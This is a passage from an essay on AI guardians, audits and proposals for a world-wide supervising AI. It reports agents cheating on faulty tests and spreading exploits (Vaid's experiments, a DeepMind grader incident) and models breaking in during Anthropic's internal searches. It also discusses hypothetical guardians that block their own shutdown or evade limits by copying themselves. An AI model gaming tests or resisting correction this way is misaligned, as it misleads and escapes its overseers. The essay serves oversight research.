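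The chapter also predicts that AI systems will monitor one another without anyone arranging it. Self-driving cars could track a car that is driving erratically, and trading programs could try to work out why another is taking extreme positions. But the Flash Crash of 2010, which the chapter also describes, is a warning against relying on this. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and sent prices crashing within minutes.

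### How an accepted cheat spreads

Guardians and agents that share a workspace can influence one another even if they are never meant to communicate. Vaid tested this among working agents in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The agents' instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore report the problem or cheat.

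When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, in which the software automatically marked programs that passed the tests as "accepted". After agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in this file, they cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents who saw only honest work.

When the AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the shared record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

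Warnings worked much better before an approval than after it. When an honest teammate warned against the cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not mark it as accepted, compared with 82% if it did.

The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared.

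The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that was impossible to complete honestly. The 94% rate is therefore a poor predictor of behavior in ordinary office work, but the comparison between accepted and rejected cheats is convincing because only the label changed.

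A wrong approval can do more harm than the action it lets through, because other agents may copy that action. Suppose ten agents share a record and the guardian accepts one agent's violation. At a copying rate of 94%, eight or nine of the others would copy it, and a guardian that accepted the original would probably accept the copies. If a miss does nine or ten times as much harm, the threshold for blocking falls by about the same factor, from 0.17% to under 0.02% in the earlier example of a one-minute delay and a ten-hour repair.

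The owner can also keep blocked actions out of any record that other agents read. Vaid suggests testing whether this stops the spread, which is easy to try. Starting a fresh session after a violation is also sensible. The experiments tested workers, so it is unknown whether reading a list of past approvals would make a guardian more permissive. But auto mode's guardian has treated a user's approval of one action as permission to repeat it, which is reason enough to show a guardian the policy and hide other guardians' verdicts.

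In an incident at Google DeepMind, AI agents could object to cheating but not intervene to stop it. The company gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, they had solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through the shared library and the agents had "solved" the other 34. About 14% of the agents cheated, while 24% refused and raised the alarm. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that objectors audited other agents' work, boycotted the task and filed complaints.

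The objectors outnumbered the cheats but, as Vaid notes, lacked the tools to stop the spread. A guardian that checks its peers must be able to freeze a shared record until a person reviews it. An owner also can't count on agents to object. In a separate incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it.

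### Auditing random samples

People can't read everything a guardian approves, but they can read a random sample. Neither the agent nor the guardian can know in advance which approvals the auditor will pick. If the auditor reads 1% of them, an error that the guardian makes 300 times has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

If a random 1% of the guardian's decisions are audited, an error it makes only once has a 1% chance of being checked. Random audits are therefore good at finding repeated errors but nearly useless against a single disastrous one, which fixed limits are better at preventing.

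The auditor can improve the odds of finding missed violations by sampling dangerous actions more heavily. For example, the auditor might read half of the guardian's approvals of irreversible actions and 1% of its other approvals. To estimate the overall miss rate, the auditor would count each violation found in the first group as two and each found in the second as a hundred. The auditor should decide each case before seeing the guardian's reasons.

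Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows both the need for such samples and their limits. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling material for METR, it discovered transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A preliminary scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

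This search discarded 98% of the transcripts before any model read them closely, and Claude then judged the conduct of Claude models. People could test the first step by reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. But finding no incidents in a sample of 3,000 would show only that fewer than about 0.1% contained one, and 0.1% of 472 million is 472,000. A model from another company could test the second step by rereading some of the transcripts that Claude had cleared.

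### Outside inspection

An outside inspector can check the guardian's operators as well as the guardian. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In that part, the company argues that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend, partly because its safeguards would probably prevent serious harm. These safeguards include monitoring AI agents working inside the company, and the report has an appendix on this monitoring and its limitations. The report also contains a review of the risk assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which would itself need checking.

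Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

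That last finding is a good reason for outside inspection, because a reader of the public report could not have reached it. But Jurkovic and colleagues based their relatively lightweight review solely on the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's account of its monitoring but not compare it with the logs or run their own attacks. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. The veto still matters, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews were never published.

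Anthropic has since given inspectors more access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). The report adds that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster.

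Outside inspection therefore requires trusting the inspector instead of the company. This is still an improvement if the inspector's mistakes and interests differ from the company's. An inspection report should state what the inspectors could examine, who could veto or redact the report, who paid, and which conclusions depend on secret evidence. METR already discloses much of this. A company that selects the evidence can influence the verdict without lying, so a guardian's inspectors should also be able to choose their own sample from the full log and submit their own test cases.

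### Who controls the guardian

A guardian can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm other people. Tallinn and Ngo point out that an AI system is always aligned with someone, and that choosing whom is a question of politics and governance. The Etzionis would give final authority to the people who build and use the technology. That protects the owner of a driverless car well enough, but it does little for an employee whose employer owns the guardian, its logs and every layer of oversight above it.

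Misusing a guardian takes no technical skill. The online shop could add a rule that escalates any staff message mentioning a union and describe it as data protection. It could also keep the same rules but lower the threshold for one critic, or exempt its executives. A large marketplace could set its guardian to require more proof from a rival's shopping agents than from its own. A manager looking for the source of a leak could search the guardian's logs for everyone who wrote to a journalist.

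The misuse of rule-enforcement tools predates today's guard models. In 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were investigating its service and to avoid giving them rides. Greyball was part of a programme that Uber had created to catch people who violated its terms of service.

Owners can make such abuse harder by separating the people who write the rules from the people who put them into force. At the shop, the data protection officer or an elected staff representative could approve each change. Before approving it, they would run the new rule on last month's records and see whose messages got different verdicts. If 38 of the 40 newly flagged messages came from three people organising a union, the rule's purpose would be obvious, whatever it was called. The same comparison works for changes to the threshold and the guard model.

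People bound by a rule should be able to read it and see when it took effect and who approved it. If publishing a rule would help attackers, the owner can keep it secret and deposit it with an outside inspector. The inspector also needs a way to confirm that the guardian is running the approved version, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

Access to the logs should be limited. Managers who set the rules need to see only totals, such as the number of blocks and successful appeals. A designated person could open an individual's record for an appeal, an incident or an audit, and the software would record who opened it and why. Neither the guardian nor the monitored system should be able to change a log entry.

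An owner who controls all the software can bypass every one of these measures. Someone the owner can't dismiss, such as a regulator or an inspector with a fixed term, should therefore hold at least one copy of the rule history and the access records. That person should also hear complaints from people who suspect the owner of using the guardian against them.

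## Judging proposals for a guardian over the whole world

Courts and regulators can restrain the owner of a company's guardian, but a guardian over the whole world would have no authority above it. Some writers want one anyway, because they expect AI and biotechnology to put catastrophic weapons within reach of small groups, and they doubt that governments can keep up. They worry mostly about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built such a guardian, so the case for it rests only on arguments.

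### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel assumed that nobody can halt technological progress and that this progress lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. One of his examples is a few hundred disaffected young scientists who team up with terrorists. The ideal protection would be an AI that makes itself vastly more intelligent while staying friendly to people, but nobody knows how to build one. Goertzel therefore suggested a temporary guardian to keep humanity safe while people work on that problem.

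The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge number of robots, and connect to factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or taking any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to prevent technologies that threatened its work, help end disease and scarcity, and listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In a later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considers a Nanny that holds back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

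### Turchin's AI police

If the Nanny is superintelligent, it will be as hard to control as the systems it is meant to prevent. Alexey Turchin tries to avoid this problem in *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated paper that cites sources up to July 2018. He proposes using narrow AI, which does particular tasks such as codebreaking or searching large databases. These systems would run an "AI police", a global surveillance network that looks for unauthorised AI research and for biological and nuclear threats. The police would put monitoring tools in every research centre capable of dangerous work.

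Someone would first need the power to impose a guardian on the whole world. Turchin thinks an intelligence agency in the United States or China is the likeliest candidate. It would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, for instance by finding a rival's nuclear weapons and working out how to disable them. It would then take over the world, set up the AI police, and either ban advanced AI research or let it continue slowly. The advantage might last no more than a year. Turchin presents this as the logical plan for a hypothetical rational agent and does not recommend it. Turchin would prefer a United Nations committee on global risks but thinks it too would need AI police. In the paper, Turchin calls for "temporary ways" to prevent superintelligence but gives no date or procedure for ending the surveillance.

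Turchin also assumed that narrow AI would stay ahead of general AI, but the opposite has happened. The guardians in wide use today run on general models. An AI police force that had to recognise forbidden research in papers, messages and code would probably need a general model too, and people would again face much of the problem of controlling general AI.

### The night watchman

The newest of the three proposals is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) by an AI alignment researcher. It mentions the scenario AI 2027, so it dates from 2025 or later. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, a government that does nothing except protect people from violence and theft and keep its monopoly on force. The post applies this idea to relations between countries.

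One proposal for a global guardian assumes that researchers have already learned to align AI, but that great danger remains. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could release a deadly virus. If one country is far ahead, a rival might start a nuclear war to avoid being at that country's mercy. The guardian would be a superhuman system, ideally built under a treaty between the United States and China, that prevents invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. National police would still handle ordinary crime. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the guardian would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the guardian would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

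The major powers would first agree on a specification of the watchman's duties. They would then inspect its training to make sure the watchman follows the specification and has no hidden backdoor. Later, they could amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

| | AI Nanny | AI police | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Protect humanity from dangerous technology, and help end disease and scarcity | Stop unauthorised AI research and other global risks | Keep the peace between states and prevent catastrophes |
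| Information | Worldwide surveillance, online and physical | Everything relevant, with no blind spots | As little as the task allows, but enough to detect bioterrorists |
| Powers | Robots, factories and vehicles | Those of the state that has taken over the world | Enough force to disarm any country |
| Capabilities | Somewhat above human, with no rapid improvement | Narrow | By far the strongest AI, and improving |
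| Goals | Fixed by its builders | Those of the state that runs it | The agreed specification |
| End | Handover within 200 years | None stated | Retirement by consensus of the major powers |

All three proposals need a guardian with vast information and powers, so its safety depends on limits to its capabilities and goals, the two kinds of limit that outside software can't enforce. The night watchman has no lasting limit on its capabilities either, so its safety depends almost entirely on its goals.

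### How each mandate grows

A guardian told to keep the peace can't do so for long without also stopping anyone from building a system that could defeat it. The night watchman would therefore block or audit every training run that might produce a rival, which means knowing what the world's large computers are doing. Goertzel's wording is broader, since the Nanny must prevent any technology that threatens its ability to pursue its other goals. That could include strong encryption, which hides messages from the Nanny's surveillance.

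The watchman would also prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through the agreed procedure. The Etzionis, by contrast, wanted an off switch on every AI system, including guardians. There is a good reason to protect the watchman, since an aggressor would try to disable it first. But the watchman would also have to stop engineers who had found a dangerous fault, or a parliament that voted to cut off the power. Goertzel considered what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after it started, but gave no answer beyond "Oops."

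The watchman would also have to keep making itself stronger so that it could allow stronger AI systems elsewhere, because its author doesn't want to hold them back permanently. To pay for this, it might earn money in the world economy, where it would compete with companies whose AI it audits. The great powers would have inspected only the first version, so they would need to inspect each later one, and would probably understand each less well than the last. The Nanny avoids this through its inhibition against rapid improvement. However, the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that an AI could get around such an inhibition by creating a copy of itself that lacks it.

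Unclear rules give a guardian still more freedom. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared Goertzel's proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, a user called jimrandomh described ways the ban on actions that most people would oppose could fail. The Nanny could influence how an action is described, which heavily affects whether people object to it. It could also divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces. Or people might come to trust the Nanny so much that they no longer objected to anything.

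The night watchman's list of duties grows over the course of the post. It includes preventing premature claims to parts of space by countries, AI-enforced dictatorship, and "underhanded negotiation tactics". The last duty would, for example, stop the United States from threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. One reader objected that most negotiation involves some leverage. A watchman with this duty would have to decide whether threatening a tariff or a troop withdrawal counts as fair bargaining, and would end up regulating diplomacy.

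### Whether a limited guardian is easier to build

Goertzel's case depends on the premise that a Nanny is much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably benefits people. Several LessWrong users rejected this. One argued that anyone who can program the right goals into a machine smarter than humans has already solved the hardest part of the problem. Jimrandomh thought a temporary cap on intelligence was a sensible safeguard during testing, but not for a system in control of the world. The Nanny's goals could drift even if its code stayed the same, because the world and the concepts it used to interpret its goals would change.

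Goertzel replied to a similar objection that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny would not do. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to state the goals correctly at the start. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the idea had promise, but found it unclear how much easier it would be to do this for a Nanny than for an AI with a freer role.

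Goertzel's reply can't be used to defend the night watchman, which does improve itself. The post proposing it simply assumes that alignment is solved. One reader asked why, in that case, we shouldn't build an AI that helps humanity to flourish instead of one that only keeps the peace. The post reasonably answers that rival governments could accept a peacekeeper and leave the larger questions until people are safer and wiser. But this political argument doesn't make the watchman any easier to build.

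### Surveillance and tyranny

A system that can find hidden weapons laboratories can also find underground publishers. Turchin warns that a takeover could lead to a totalitarian world government, and that corrupt officials could run the system for their own profit. Turchin also worries that the system would miss the people in charge of the police.

Defenders can answer that an AI inspector would protect privacy better than a human one. A commenter on the night-watchman post noted that human investigators who search for bioweapons will remember everything else they see. The operators of an AI inspector could wipe its memory after each search and release only its report on weapons. But whoever controls the rules could still add political dissent to the list of things to report, and another commenter thought governments would be tempted to use such searches for other purposes.

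Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent guardian to stop the settlers from destroying the universe, seizing others' property or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Its authors argue that no government today should have such surveillance powers, and say they would probably oppose their own plan without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only this narrow code. That is also a good condition for a guardian on Earth, but nobody can meet it yet, because tests can't rule out hidden goals in a highly capable model.

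Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that creating any entity that decides humanity's fate, even a perfectly safe one, is unethical because people value determining their own lives. Goertzel accepts that the Nanny is "odious" and compares it to government, which is also odious but keeps armed gangs from taking over. But people can vote out many governments and have overthrown others, while the Nanny would be too powerful to overthrow. Cortese's objection seems to be to how much the guardian decides, since the paper treats a less intelligent Nanny as a possible aid to enforcing international law.

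### A temporary guardian that stays

Another commenter on Althaus's post pointed out that Britain's present income tax, which dates from 1842, is officially temporary but has been renewed every year since. Goertzel's own answers suggest that the Nanny could be extended in the same way. If nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years, one obvious possibility would be to launch it again for another couple of centuries. If someone solved them after 20 years, people would still have to wait the other 180, even though the original list required a handover "within" 200 years, which would allow an earlier one.

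The handover also conflicts with the Nanny's other duties. Its successor would be a more intelligent AI, the kind of technology that could threaten it, and preparing the successor would require research and prototypes. The builders would need to add an exception for supervised research, and someone would have to decide which projects qualified.

The night watchman has no fixed term and can be retired only by consensus. If five major powers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to retire it, all five would agree only 33% of the time. In practice, the powers that benefited most from the guardian would be the least likely to agree. One reader noticed a related problem with banning war, which is the last resort in today's negotiations. If the status quo simply continues when talks fail under a ban, a country that likes the status quo can refuse every proposal.

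The drafters could reverse the default, so that the guardian retires unless every power votes to renew it. Then no country would be stuck with it, but a country that wanted to start a war could end the guardian on its own. A notice period of several years would give the others time to prepare, but it would keep an unwanted guardian in place for those years.

### Getting the great powers to agree

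One critic of the post doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. The author is more hopeful and points to the United States Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because they all wanted a union.

That example also shows that a compromise can harm people who had no say in it, in this case enslaved people. The Constitution protected the slave trade from a federal ban until 1808. The compromise held the union together for about seventy years, until the states fought a civil war over slavery.

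Even with agreed rules, each power would have to believe that the others had not secretly kept control of the guardian. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could promise not to use a decisive advantage from AI against its rivals. If rivals were very confident that it would gain that advantage and use it against them, a credible promise would be difficult, though perhaps feasible with great effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, which is the more realistic case according to the paper, partial reassurance could be enough to keep them from attacking first. An imperfectly verified guardian might therefore still reduce the risk of war, as long as no power was certain of a betrayal.

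### The Taiwan test

The hardest part of the agreement may be Taiwan, which governs itself and which China claims as its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The night-watchman post's author would like the watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion, but accepts that the specification might need an explicit exception to get China to sign.

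Suppose the watchman, whose central duty is to stop invasions of sovereign states, sees Chinese troops boarding ships. China would describe a landing on Taiwan as an internal matter, and most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, so the general rule doesn't settle whether the watchman should intervene.

An exception for Taiwan would have to specify whether it covers a blockade, missiles, or only a landing. One reader asked what the guardian should do if China merely sent police officers to arrest people. The exception would also have to state what happens if the United States comes to Taiwan's defence. If the guardian allows the Chinese attack but stops American ships from attacking the Chinese fleet, it gives the island to China, and Taiwan is worse off than it would be without a guardian. If it stops neither side, it permits a war between nuclear powers, which the proposal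 was chiefly meant to prevent.

The post suggests several ways to settle unclear cases, and each gives the decision to someone different:

| Who decides | Basis for the decision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The powers that write the specification | An exception agreed in advance | Taiwan may have no part in the agreement |
| A panel of people, with or without AI help | Its reading of the rules | The powers must agree on its members, and troops may land before it rules |
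| The watchman, by simulating a panel | What the simulated people would agree | The watchman determines the limits of its own authority |
| The watchman, by working out a fair bargain | The relative power of the world powers | Weak countries get the least protection |
| The major powers, by amending the rules | Consensus | China or the United States can block any change |

When a rule is unclear, an ordinary guardian should pause the action that is harder to undo and ask a person. Here that would mean stopping the ships while a panel decides, because an occupation is much harder to reverse than a delay. China would probably see this default as a ruling against it and refuse to sign. The drafters can write a clear rule that one side rejects, or a vague one that both sides accept because each expects to win the argument later, which would leave the dispute unresolved until the ships are already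 at sea.

### Dividing or weakening the guardian

The post offers several variations in case the full plan is unrealistic. One replaces the single guardian with separate systems, such as one that guards against biological threats, one that prevents the release of unsafe AI, and one that helps countries negotiate. This brings back limits on each system's task and powers, since a system that looks for dangerous viruses doesn't need to be able to sink ships. The builders could also start with the biological guardian, on which governments probably disagree least, and leave Taiwan out of its mandate.

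Another variation has two national guardians. The Chinese one would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee the rest of the world, so neither country would have to trust a shared system. But the post describes how this could fail over Taiwan, with the American guardian trying to stop an invasion and the Chinese guardian trying to stop the American one. Turchin adds that two such powers might each rush to build a superintelligence to break the balance.

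The watchman could also consist of three systems: one that decides on an action, a second that checks that it is within the mandate, and a third that carries it out. This helps protect against a fault or backdoor in any one of them, as long as the others don't share it. It doesn't help with Taiwan, because the second system would apply the same unclear rule.

Using several designs has a cost that Forethought discusses for its space colonies. If every guardian is identical, one bug affects them all. If the designs differ, there is a greater chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With ten designs, the chance that at least one has a flaw is

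1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

while the chance that all ten do is negligible. Different designs are therefore safer if the danger is that the guardians seize power together. Identical ones are safer if a single failure would be enough for disaster, as when one faulty guardian lets a rogue superintelligence escape.

The mildest versions don't let the guardian use force. The watchman could rely on diplomacy, which would make it much less dangerous but also unable to stop a determined invader. Or governments could sign a conventional treaty instead of creating a guardian, which the post suggests for a world where AI develops gradually and people don't fully trust AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of such a treaty. Each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing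 so. Some less advanced AI work could continue under international supervision. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

A treaty of this kind requires governments to agree on much less than the night watchman does. They don't have to settle who owns Taiwan or hand their armies' role to a machine, and they can leave if the treaty goes wrong. But leaving restarts the race, and a reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that both governments might secretly run powerful systems while the deal was in force.

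Another reader doubted that a treaty would work if researchers discovered a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they could not check every office and basement without the kind of surveillance that Goertzel and Turchin had in mind. Others in the discussion thought such a discovery unlikely, because most progress in algorithms has depended on large amounts of computing power. If they are right, inspectors can enforce a treaty by watching a limited number of buildings, and the case for a guardian that watches everyone is much weaker.
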